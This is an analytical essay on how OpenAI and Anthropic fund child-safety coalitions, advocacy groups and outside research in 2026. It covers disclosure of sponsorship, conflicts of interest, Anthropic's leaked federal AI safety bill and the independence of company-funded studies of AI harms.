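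In March the firms changed their request and asked groups, including some they had approached before, to endorse a list of "core policy principles for AI child safety". The Standard called the principles vague but fairly uncontroversial. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations, and this time its homepage and list of members did not mention OpenAI, even in small print.

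Two of the coalition's 14 members resigned once they learned who was funding it. A third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard's reporter called. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling" and called the organisers' emails "pretty misleading", but did not accuse the organisers of lying. Wilkins recounts in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out in time and declined to join. Golin said he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it deals with children.

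The coalition's emails had named several Assembly members as collaborators, but their offices told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one office did not know who its members were. If a charity joined partly because it believed that lawmakers were already involved, it had been misled about their involvement as well as the money.

The headline of Wilkins's article goes too far, because it implies that OpenAI secretly paid for the nonprofits' own work. No report shows that any of the 14 received money from OpenAI. They endorsed a campaign that the company paid for. This differs from the worked example, because the groups got nothing in return except the hope of better law. It was also much cheaper for OpenAI than ten grants would have been, because the company only had to spend time asking for endorsements.

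OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before the article appeared. Common Sense Media responded mainly by turning to the legislature. On 26 March, nine days after its industry partner launched the coalition to promote their shared proposal, Common Sense Media endorsed a new bill on children's chatbots. In *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), Steyer criticised the industry bluntly, praising the bill's three authors for "doing what the industry has refused to do".

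### A public filing and an incomplete invitation

OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. California requires a sponsored political committee to include its sponsor's name in its own, and the committee's name in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". The lawyer Ann O'Leary signed the filing on 22 January. She had previously defended OpenAI's subpoenas of nonprofits by arguing that the public should know who funded the company's critics.

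The table shows where a charity could have learned of OpenAI's role in early 2026.

| When | Where | How OpenAI appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Joint public announcement | As a partner in the initiative |
| 22 January | State filing | As the committee's sponsor |
| February | Emails asking groups to support the initiative | In small print on an attached flyer |
| March | Emails asking groups to endorse principles | Not named in the text |
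| From 17 March | Coalition's homepage and list of members | Not named |

OpenAI can fairly reply that its involvement was never a secret. The company had announced the initiative nationally, and the coalition's name was almost the same as the Act's. A charity's director could have found the connection with a quick search for that name. NBC Bay Area told its viewers about OpenAI and the coalition, according to Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But it reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with a group", which makes it sound as if the group already existed, when OpenAI had founded and paid for it.

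However, a charity director who receives an email asking for support has no reason to check a state database. The filing helps reporters, lawyers and political opponents, who usually read it after a campaign has begun. The charity needs the information earlier, when it decides whether to lend its name, and the sender already has it. If the sender leaves it out, dozens of recipients, most of them smaller and busier, have to look for it themselves.

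The February emails were also more misleading than if they had named no sponsor, which might have led a careful reader to ask who was paying. They named Common Sense, which was accurate about who wrote the initiative but gave readers a reason to stop asking. The flyer's small print probably met the legal requirement for ballot-measure advertising. That requirement probably no longer applied once the organisers were promoting general principles instead of a measure, which may explain why the small print disappeared. The groups' endorsements became easier to obtain at the same time.

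Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, told the Standard that the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", meaning a corporate campaign that imitates a grassroots one. That description fits the website better than the whole effort. Common Sense, which wrote the measure, is a real organisation with a long record on child safety. Up to 12 members stayed for the time being. Some may have known about OpenAI all along, and others may have cared more about the principles than about who paid to promote them.

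OpenAI would have kept the support of those groups if it had disclosed its role, and the groups that objected could have refused, which is the purpose of disclosure. Listing a group that would have refused had it known who was asking also misleads legislators, who take its endorsement for an independent opinion. At a minimum, whoever asks for an endorsement should name the main funder in the message itself.

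Some coverage also pointed to Altman's personal interests. He chairs World, a company whose identity checks can verify age, and mandatory age checks could increase demand for them. There is no evidence that these interests shaped the initiative, and age checks were common in child-safety proposals from groups with no stake in the business. Still, a charity deciding whether to endorse age checks might reasonably want to know about Altman's role at World.

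### The letter from groups outside the deal

The partnership divided child-safety groups well before the dispute over emails. On 17 March, the day the coalition launched, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, announced that it had joined child-safety advocates, civil-society groups and technology policy organisations in signing a letter that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. The initiative was only on hold by then, so its sponsors could still have revived it if talks with legislators went badly.

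EPIC (2026) argued that the initiative "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". It said that the initiative's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it would set a precedent for letting companies write the rules for harms they had caused. The signers wrote that a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules". At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

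The objection about lawsuits concerns the content of the deal, and Common Sense could have answered it by explaining why enforcement by the attorney general would work well enough. But improving the text could not answer the objection about who writes the rules, because a group that holds this view will oppose even a good measure if OpenAI helped write it. That is a defensible position on how laws should be made, but it rules out the kind of compromise Common Sense had negotiated.

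Groups that disliked this initiative had good reason to fight it before it reached the ballot. Under California's constitution, legislators generally cannot amend a law passed by initiative without voters' approval, unless the initiative itself allows it. A weak initiative may therefore last much longer than a weak bill, which legislators can improve the following year.

The letter shows that the groups were split, but not that OpenAI's money caused the split. They already disagreed about how far to trust companies and how much a modest but certain gain was worth. OpenAI's offer forced them to act on those disagreements in public. The company then paid for outreach that made the division more bitter, because groups on both sides had to ask what their allies had known.

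### What became of the effort

The initiative never reached the November ballot. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, says that critics had objected to both the measure and the way its sponsors had proposed it, and that Common Sense and OpenAI "halted the effort". The bill that Steyer had endorsed and a parallel Assembly bill took its place. According to the analysis, both bills were meant to build on the initiative's framework.

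By the summer, much of the split had healed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of supporters for SB 1119 included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Los Angeles school district, and Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. EPIC and Fairplay were listed as neither supporters nor opponents. Several children's groups wanted a stronger bill, in particular one that would clearly stop chatbots from simulating friendship or affection with children. OpenAI and the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition were also on neither list.

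OpenAI later wrote to Newsom, on 28 August, that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, and presented the bill as building on its own work, including its "leadership" on the Act (OpenAI, 2026). O'Leary also signed this letter, and she did not mention the coalition. The Legislature passed the bill under the name Adam's Law. *A Victory for Children* (California Senate) reports that the legislators who authored the bill called it the most comprehensive protection in the country for children who use chatbots. In September Newsom signed a set of child-protection laws that limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026).

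OpenAI lobbied against AB 1064 in 2025 but publicly supported a related bill, SB 1119, less than a year later. Supporting this compromise also put the company at odds with part of its own industry, since in July the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet had both opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

OpenAI may have won a concession before it changed its position. The July version of the bill would have required chatbots to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. In August the company praised lawmakers for trying to preserve "responsible uses of memory", which suggests that they had softened this default or that OpenAI interpreted it generously.

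Common Sense criticised OpenAI despite their partnership. In October, *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported that Common Sense was urging OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether after testing had found flaws in the company's safeguards. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited those safeguards to Newsom as evidence of its commitment to young people. Few of OpenAI's partners have criticised a major product so directly.

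### When a divided movement wins more

A company does not always gain by splitting a coalition. Sociologists use the term "radical flank" for the members of a movement whose demands or methods go further than the moderates'. A radical flank can hurt the moderates by making the whole cause look extreme, but it can also help them, because officials and companies would rather deal with moderates than with the radicals.

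Herbert Haines documented how radical groups can help moderate ones raise money in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He collected figures on the outside income of seven American civil-rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. As protest became more militant and riots broke out in many cities, foundations, corporations and other white-led institutions gave much more money to moderate organisations such as the National Urban League. Groups that became more radical, such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost outside support. Haines concluded that the radicals had made backing the moderates more urgent for these donors.

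It is hard to use the study to dismiss worries about company money, because the benefit it measured was money. Donors responded to a threat by funding the part of the movement they found most acceptable. The moderates could do a great deal of good with larger budgets, and the period brought major civil-rights laws. But in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), a study of foundation grants to the same movement, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert saw such patronage as a way of channelling protest into professional organisations. Grants to moderates can rise when a movement wins, but they can also be a substitute for winning.

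In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects public support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group. The researchers varied whether the second group was radical in its aims or its tactics, but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

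People who read about radical tactics, such as destroying property, supported the moderate group more. The contrast made the moderate group seem less radical, so readers identified with it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. In 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported a similar pattern outside the laboratory, based on a later survey of the British public. After Just Stop Oil activists blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation.

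These experiments fit the California dispute poorly. The groups that opposed the initiative wrote a letter, which is a very moderate tactic. They differed from Common Sense in what they would accept, and that kind of difference had no effect in the experiments. The experiments also measured ordinary people's sympathy for a group, whereas the California groups needed concessions from a company and votes from legislators.

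Bargaining better explains how the outsiders might have helped. OpenAI wanted a lasting settlement that it could present as the choice of child-safety advocates. Common Sense could not deliver that while respected groups rejected the initiative, even if it wanted to. But it could truthfully tell OpenAI that the other groups would keep fighting unless the company made concessions. Common Sense's original initiative may have similarly given OpenAI a reason to start negotiating in 2025.

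The right to sue provides a rough test. The joint initiative omitted it, which was one of the main complaints of the groups that refused to join. The version of SB 1119 before the committee in July allowed children who suffered harm, or their parents, to sue for damages, while much of the rest resembled the initiative. This suggests that Common Sense got OpenAI to accept most of a framework, and that the groups that stayed out helped to add something OpenAI had not offered. Those groups were not the only influence, because the bill's authors had their own views and the families' lawsuits were in the news. O'Leary's August letter listed the provisions OpenAI supported, and the right to sue was not among them.

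The division helped because the groups outside OpenAI's coalition could still change the result after Common Sense had made its deal. If the initiative had gone to the ballot and passed, those groups would have had little to bargain with, and legislators might have treated the matter as closed. It also helped that enough groups stayed outside. If OpenAI had persuaded all of them to join, Common Sense would have had no outside groups to point to when it asked for more.

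## What happens when an AI company funds groups that want AI regulated?

OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote child-safety rules that it had helped to negotiate. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that already wanted AI regulated. The danger is less obvious than with a grant to a critic, because Anthropic had no opposition to win over. People who object to such funding say that the group may come to prefer regulation that suits its donor, that it may keep quiet when the donor does something it would condemn in another company, and that its funding may make people suspicious of groups that never took any.

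### Two gifts of $20 million

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action as a 501(c)(4). Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the group on 12 February, complaining that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. The largest of these, Leading the Future, is backed by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by then, and called Anthropic an outlier in its industry.

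The announcement listed four priorities that Public First Action would pursue:

- rules that make the leading AI companies show the public how they manage risks;
- a strong federal framework, with no override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- regulation aimed at the most pressing dangers, which it named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

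Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. The first priority would do that, but export controls also slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A policy can benefit both the country and the donor, so this overlap proves little about Anthropic's motives.

By the time Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift on 21 July, it considered transparency alone "insufficient" and wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. It had moved towards supporting stricter rules in the five months since its first gift. Public First Action probably had little to do with that, because Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, including one of its own models finding thousands of serious software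 flaws.

### How much of the money is Anthropic's

The public figures give only rough limits on Anthropic's share of the group's funding.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's gifts so far | Group's total | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $20 million | Nearly $50 million | Just over 40% |
| 30 June | $20 million | More than $80 million | Under 25% |
| 21 July | $40 million | More than $100 million | Under 40% |

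The February total is the least reliable. Carson gave it to the New York Times, and a spokesman later would not say whether it covered the nonprofit or the super PACs linked to it. The June total is the group's own count, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, which also said that Anthropic had not given again since February. The July total adds the second gift to the June count. Any other donations since June would make Anthropic's share smaller.

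Other donors had therefore given more than $60 million by the end of June, $20 million of which may have arrived in the last ten days. Public First Action could survive losing Anthropic's funding, though it would have to shrink. But it does not name those other donors. If many are Anthropic's employees or investors, the group depends on the company's fortunes much more than the table suggests.

### A condition that nobody mentioned

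A week after the first gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the group's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favoured AI safety rules. Other outlets also assumed Anthropic was paying for election campaigns.

*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an April article on the AI news site Transformer, revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using its gift to influence federal elections. Neither side had disclosed this condition publicly. Anthropic confirmed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. In July, Anthropic said the ban covered both gifts and also applied to state and local elections.

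Transformer argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First Action. Politicians might be braver about regulation if they thought a rich company would defend them at election time, and other donors might want to join a well-funded effort. Anthropic went beyond what the law required by disclosing the gift at all. But for two months it let people believe something important and false about what the money could do.

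The ban also limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it seems to. Lawyers usually interpret the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep election work below half of its spending. Suppose the group raised $80 million, including Anthropic's $20 million, and spent it all. It could spend almost $40 million of the other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have $60 million and could spend almost $30 million on elections. The gift would therefore allow up to $10 million more in election spending, even if all of it paid for public education.

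This extra room may not have mattered in practice. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a database of political spending, puts the linked super PACs' election spending at $23.3 million, below either limit. Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements that praised a New Jersey congressman and told voters to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Tax law does not necessarily count such advertisements as election work.

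By April the nonprofit had given at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. It could not use Anthropic's money for this, so all of it came from donors whose names are not public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that the group lists accountability and transparency first among its AI policy issues. The group declined to comment on its donors, as a matter of general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard". Many American political groups do the same, but the practice is awkward for a group that asks companies to be open.

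### Gifts from founders and employees

Super PACs must name their donors, so more is public about gifts from Anthropic's staff. Citation Needed lists $3.15 million in gifts from people at the company to the super PACs linked to Public First Action. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, as *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also reported. Four members of the technical staff gave between $250,000 and just under $1 million each.

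These gifts are personal donations, though the database groups them under the name "Anthropic PBC". The company's ban on election spending does not apply to them. The super PACs recorded about $12.9 million in income. The nonprofit supplied roughly $8.5 million of that, and Anthropic's staff gave nearly three quarters of the rest. These proportions may change, because the recorded income is well below the recorded spending.

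Employees' political donations are their own decisions, not their employer's. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that some of OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted him to lose. Donations by Anthropic's staff are harder to interpret because they matched their boss's politics. Many of these employees joined the company because they worried about AI's dangers, and would probably support safety candidates wherever they worked.

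But they also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a financial interest in the details of regulation. If a researcher holds $10 million in shares, a strict law that lowers the company's value by 10% costs her $1 million. She gains $1 million if a law burdens competitors more than Anthropic and raises its value by 10%. She may sincerely want the best law for the public and still find the arguments for the second law a little more persuasive.

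Giving the shares away does not entirely remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. This leaves the donors with less to gain personally, but it gives the charities expecting the shares a financial interest in their price. An advocacy group counting on $5 million in pledged shares would lose $500,000 if a law it supported cut the share price by a tenth. The conflict is much smaller if donors sell the shares first and give cash, which will be easier once Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange.

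Some of the largest donors to AI safety groups have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Coefficient Giving, also invested. Both were funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so their investments cannot explain why they started. But a group with a grant from either of them has a financial link to Anthropic, even if it has never dealt with the company.

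### The charge that safety groups are Anthropic's allies

On 17 September 2026, the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published an investigation that accused Anthropic's allies of backing organisations that warn the public about AI. Its headline was *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

"Allies" is a vague word. It could mean the company, its employees, its investors, or people who share its views but have no stake in it, and Anthropic has far more control over some of these than others. It can stop paying a group it funds directly, but it can't stop grants from a foundation whose donor bought Anthropic shares years ago. The accusation is a reasonable basis for requesting disclosure, but it does not show that Anthropic directs what the groups say.

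One of the organisations involved is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporters who cover AI. The center also publishes Transformer, which exposed the hidden condition on Anthropic's gift, so any support from Anthropic's allies did not prevent unfavourable coverage of the company.

OpenAI had pursued the same suspicion through its subpoenas in 2025. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the company's critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, according to The Decoder. She asked whether their backers held shares in competitors, which is a better question than whether a company has funded them directly, because it also covers investors and employees. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, replied that her group respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed. Her colleague Nathan Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people might "actually care about this".

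Even when a group is sincere, it would take a list of donors to show who funds it. But a small nonprofit may have good reasons not to give that list to a company that is using a lawsuit to demand it. The same question about funding applies to Brockman's personal gifts to Leading the Future, since he owns a large stake in OpenAI.

A group that hides its donors also makes other groups less credible. Suppose ten safety groups testify for a bill and three have company money. A legislator who cannot tell which three may treat each of the ten as 30% likely to be speaking for a company. If the three disclose their funding, the legislator can discount them and listen to the other seven without suspicion. Much of the harm from the three groups' secrecy therefore falls on the other seven, which can do little about it except publish their own donors.

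PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* cites a Wall Street Journal report that critics also accuse the company of using regulation to hinder competition, which it denies. Anthropic says that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare start-ups. But a company that had just become large enough for the rules to apply would have to build testing and reporting systems that Anthropic already has. That is a real advantage for Anthropic, though almost any safety rule would favor companies that had already taken precautions.

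Safety organisations have no common policy on such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, has said it accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of those companies. Public First Action takes money directly from the company. All three have some connection to the industry, and a group that refused all such support would have trouble finding donors who understood AI and had no investments in it.

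### Anthropic's leaked bill

A leak tested whether safety groups would criticise Anthropic. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected the policy framework the company had published earlier that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

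The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

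Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified two main weaknesses. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding audit. And the court would have to weigh the harm to a developer of blocking its model, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did consider Anthropic's provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

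Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* had reported the company's public view that Congress should not override such laws without a "rigorous" federal law. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

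Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that the company had written the draft because lawmakers wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He conceded less on blocking models, arguing that such a large power needed protection against abuse.

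Anthropic had some reason to worry about abuse, because the government had briefly shut down two of its models earlier in the year. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, took that danger seriously but thought the company had put its business first. He believed that officials facing a possible catastrophe must be able to stop a model at once and argue in court afterwards.

### Who criticised the donor

Many safety groups neither defended the draft nor kept quiet, which is evidence against the idea that they were Anthropic's agents. The table lists the groups' publicly known links to Anthropic's money and their reactions to the company in October and November.

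| Group or person | Link to Anthropic's money | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | None known | Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" |
| LawAI, a legal research group | No company gift known | Charlie Bullock warned of weak audits |
| AVERI | Gifts from staff of AI companies it has not named | Nat Purser criticised the lack of a federal regulator that could adapt |
| Alex Bores | Super PACs that Anthropic's staff help to fund spent $13.2 million supporting him | Criticised the draft |
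| Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute | Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute | Signed a statement against Anthropic |
| Public First Action | $40 million from the company | No known public statement on the draft |

Encode's reaction is the most relevant evidence on the charge that unfunded groups secretly side with Anthropic. OpenAI had suspected Encode of working for Anthropic, but when Anthropic proposed a weak bill, Encode attacked the company as openly as it had attacked OpenAI. Bores is the best evidence that a beneficiary of Anthropic-linked money can still criticise the company, although his primary was over by October, so he had less to lose than a candidate still campaigning.

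Tegmark and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and one of xAI's co-founders also signed. O'Leary's question about who stands behind a critic is therefore fair to ask about Anthropic's critics too.

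One of Public First Action's four priorities was to oppose any override of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, so it had a particular reason to comment on the draft. Critics thought the draft failed that condition. In June, speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a separate advocacy group, Carson had criticized another federal bill. In a story carried by ArcaMax, he called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" and objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard for state rules into a maximum.

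Carson's public position on state laws was stricter than his donor's draft, which is some evidence against the charge that the group's leaders simply want what Anthropic wants. But he is not known to have criticized the draft for falling short of that position, which fits the charge that funded groups avoid criticizing their donors.

The group may have had innocent reasons for not objecting publicly. It was busy with the midterm elections, which were less than three weeks away. The draft was a leaked discussion paper that no member of Congress had introduced, and Anthropic promised changes within days. Carson may have complained to the company in private, or may have thought a national system of outside evaluation was worth more than the state laws it would replace. Still, Encode and LawAI responded over a weekend, and a short public objection would have been easy for a group that had raised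 more than $60 million from other donors.

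## Can research on AI harms and safety stay independent when AI companies pay for it?

Researchers funded by AI companies have much the same conflict of interest as funded advocacy groups, but judges and legislators tend to give the researchers' findings more weight. A company can also shape research without asking anyone to keep quiet, because it chooses which questions to fund and controls much of the data needed to answer them.

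OpenAI opened a grant programme on AI and mental health on 1 December 2025. OpenAI (2025) offered $5,000 to $100,000 per project, up to $2 million in all, and gave researchers 19 days to apply. The money came from the business, not the OpenAI Foundation. In a January update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI reported more than 1,000 entries and said its own experts had reviewed them. It did not name the winners or say how many there were, though the $2 million would cover only 20 projects at the maximum grant.

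OpenAI suggested nine research topics. Most would help it improve its product, including how people in different cultures express distress and how a chatbot should speak to someone who is grieving. None is about how often chatbot use makes people ill, although researchers could propose other topics. OpenAI wanted datasets, tests and scoring guides that could inform its own safety work. This research is worthwhile because better safeguards may save lives, but it is close to work that OpenAI would otherwise have to pay its own staff to do.

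### The grantwashing argument

Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, dismissed the programme two and a half weeks after it opened. J. Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, and Avriel Epps, of the University of California, Riverside, both study how technology affects people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Good research on mental-health harms needs large samples, access to patients and several studies in sequence, and OpenAI's grants are too small to pay for that.
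2. OpenAI holds back its records of how people use ChatGPT, which would help researchers most.
3. Small studies without those records produce inconclusive results, so harms for which the company might be liable go on looking uncertain.
4. Scientists who take the money lose the trust of the families, courts and legislators who need their evidence.

The argument does not depend on OpenAI's intentions. But the timing looked bad for the company, because a week earlier its lawyers had argued in court that it was not to blame for a California teenager's suicide.

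Matias and Epps see a precedent in Meta, which in 2019 announced grants of $50,000 to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling they cite, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability. So a company can pay for outside research while interfering with its own. The ruling does not show whether the six grants produced bad science.

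### What a small grant can and cannot settle

The median research grant from the National Institute of Mental Health, the main US government funder in the field, was $642,918 in 2024. OpenAI's largest award was less than a sixth of that, and its whole programme would have funded about three such grants. The gap may be wider, because US health agencies usually count awards one year at a time and many grants run for several years.

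A small grant may pay for a study too small to detect a real harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1% of teenagers who rarely use chatbots have a mental-health crisis in a given year, and researchers want to know whether heavy use raises the rate to 1.5%. They would need about 7,700 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $50 per participant, that costs $770,000. A $100,000 grant would cover 2,000 teenagers in total, enough to reliably detect only a rise to about 2.7%. If heavy use did raise the rate to 1.5%, the smaller study would probably find no significant effect, and a company's lawyer could cite that result.

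But Matias and Epps go too far when they write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. Whether they do depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot misses teenage slang for suicide can run a few thousand scripted conversations and get a clear answer for much less than $100,000. Interviews with people who became delusional while using a chatbot can show what a larger study should measure. The National Institutes of Health has long offered small grants of up to $50,000 a year for two years, mainly for pilot studies. Those grants make sense because a researcher with a promising pilot can then apply for a large grant. OpenAI offered no follow-up grants in December 2025, though it said in January that it was looking for ways to expand the programme.

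### What access to usage data would require

The complaint that outside researchers lack access to company data is stronger, because a larger grant would not solve that problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 users would include about three such people, while OpenAI could identify more than a million among the roughly 800 million weekly users it had then.

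A useful study would combine OpenAI's records with health information, which the company mostly lacks. Researchers would recruit participants through clinics or schools and get their consent to link the two. OpenAI would supply each person's hours of use, the model and safeguards in place at the time, and any warnings its systems had raised. The researchers could analyze the data inside a secure system, so that nobody had to hand over whole conversations. They would also need a written right to publish whatever they found, because otherwise OpenAI could end their access if it disliked the results.

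OpenAI has good reasons to be careful with chat records. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and they mention friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Removing names does not reliably make these conversations anonymous. A less admirable reason is that the records could help families who are suing the company.

Privacy is not an absolute barrier to studying chatbot conversations. In research published with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, OpenAI used automated tools to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without having people read them, and the MIT team ran a four-week trial with almost 1,000 participants. OpenAI was a partner in that work and could decide whether it happened. Matias and Epps want a standing programme open to researchers the company did not pick. They note that European regulators were still deciding whether OpenAI would have to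 give researchers data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms.

Researchers can get some data without the company's help, because ChatGPT users can download and donate their chat histories. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their histories don't include the company's internal warnings or experiments.

### Spending scientists' credibility

Matias and Epps report from their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. An opposing lawyer can also bring up the grant whenever the scientist testifies. Both problems arise even if the scientist's work is flawless and the company never tried to influence anything. A $5,000 grant could therefore harm a researcher far more than it helps.

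This step is the hardest to test because the evidence for it is first-hand experience, without numbers. It matters much more for some projects than for others. A psychologist who interviews bereaved families needs their trust, so she has good reason to refuse the company's money. A computer scientist who tests whether safeguards recognize slang doesn't need that trust, and other people can repeat her tests. If every careful scientist refused the money, though, the company would probably fund less careful ones, whose studies would still be published.

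### The $5 million programme on adolescents

OpenAI's next programme, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), was larger. It offered $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, especially their social and emotional development.

| | Mental health, December 2025 | Adolescents, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to $2 million | Up to $5 million |
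| Largest award | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Time to apply | 19 days | Four weeks |
| Who selects | OpenAI's researchers and experts | OpenAI's internal experts and advisers |
| Usage data | None offered | None offered |
| Publication | No stated requirement | Encouraged but not required |

The new maximum is more than one and a half times the median federal grant, which largely resolves the complaint about size, although five awards at that level would use up the budget. The topics are also better, because OpenAI now asks directly how patterns of use relate to teenagers' development. Its reviewers will consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, even if those findings are unfavourable to AI companies.

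The complaint about data still applies, because OpenAI does not offer applicants its own records. They must show that they can reach the teenagers they want to study. OpenAI may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT, and it scores proposals partly on how well they complement its internal research. Winners must send a progress report, with early findings where appropriate, in the first quarter of 2027 and a final report later. The company could therefore learn of a harm well before parents do, which is useful if it fixes the problem quickly. However, the grant's rules do not prevent a researcher from withholding an awkward result from publication.

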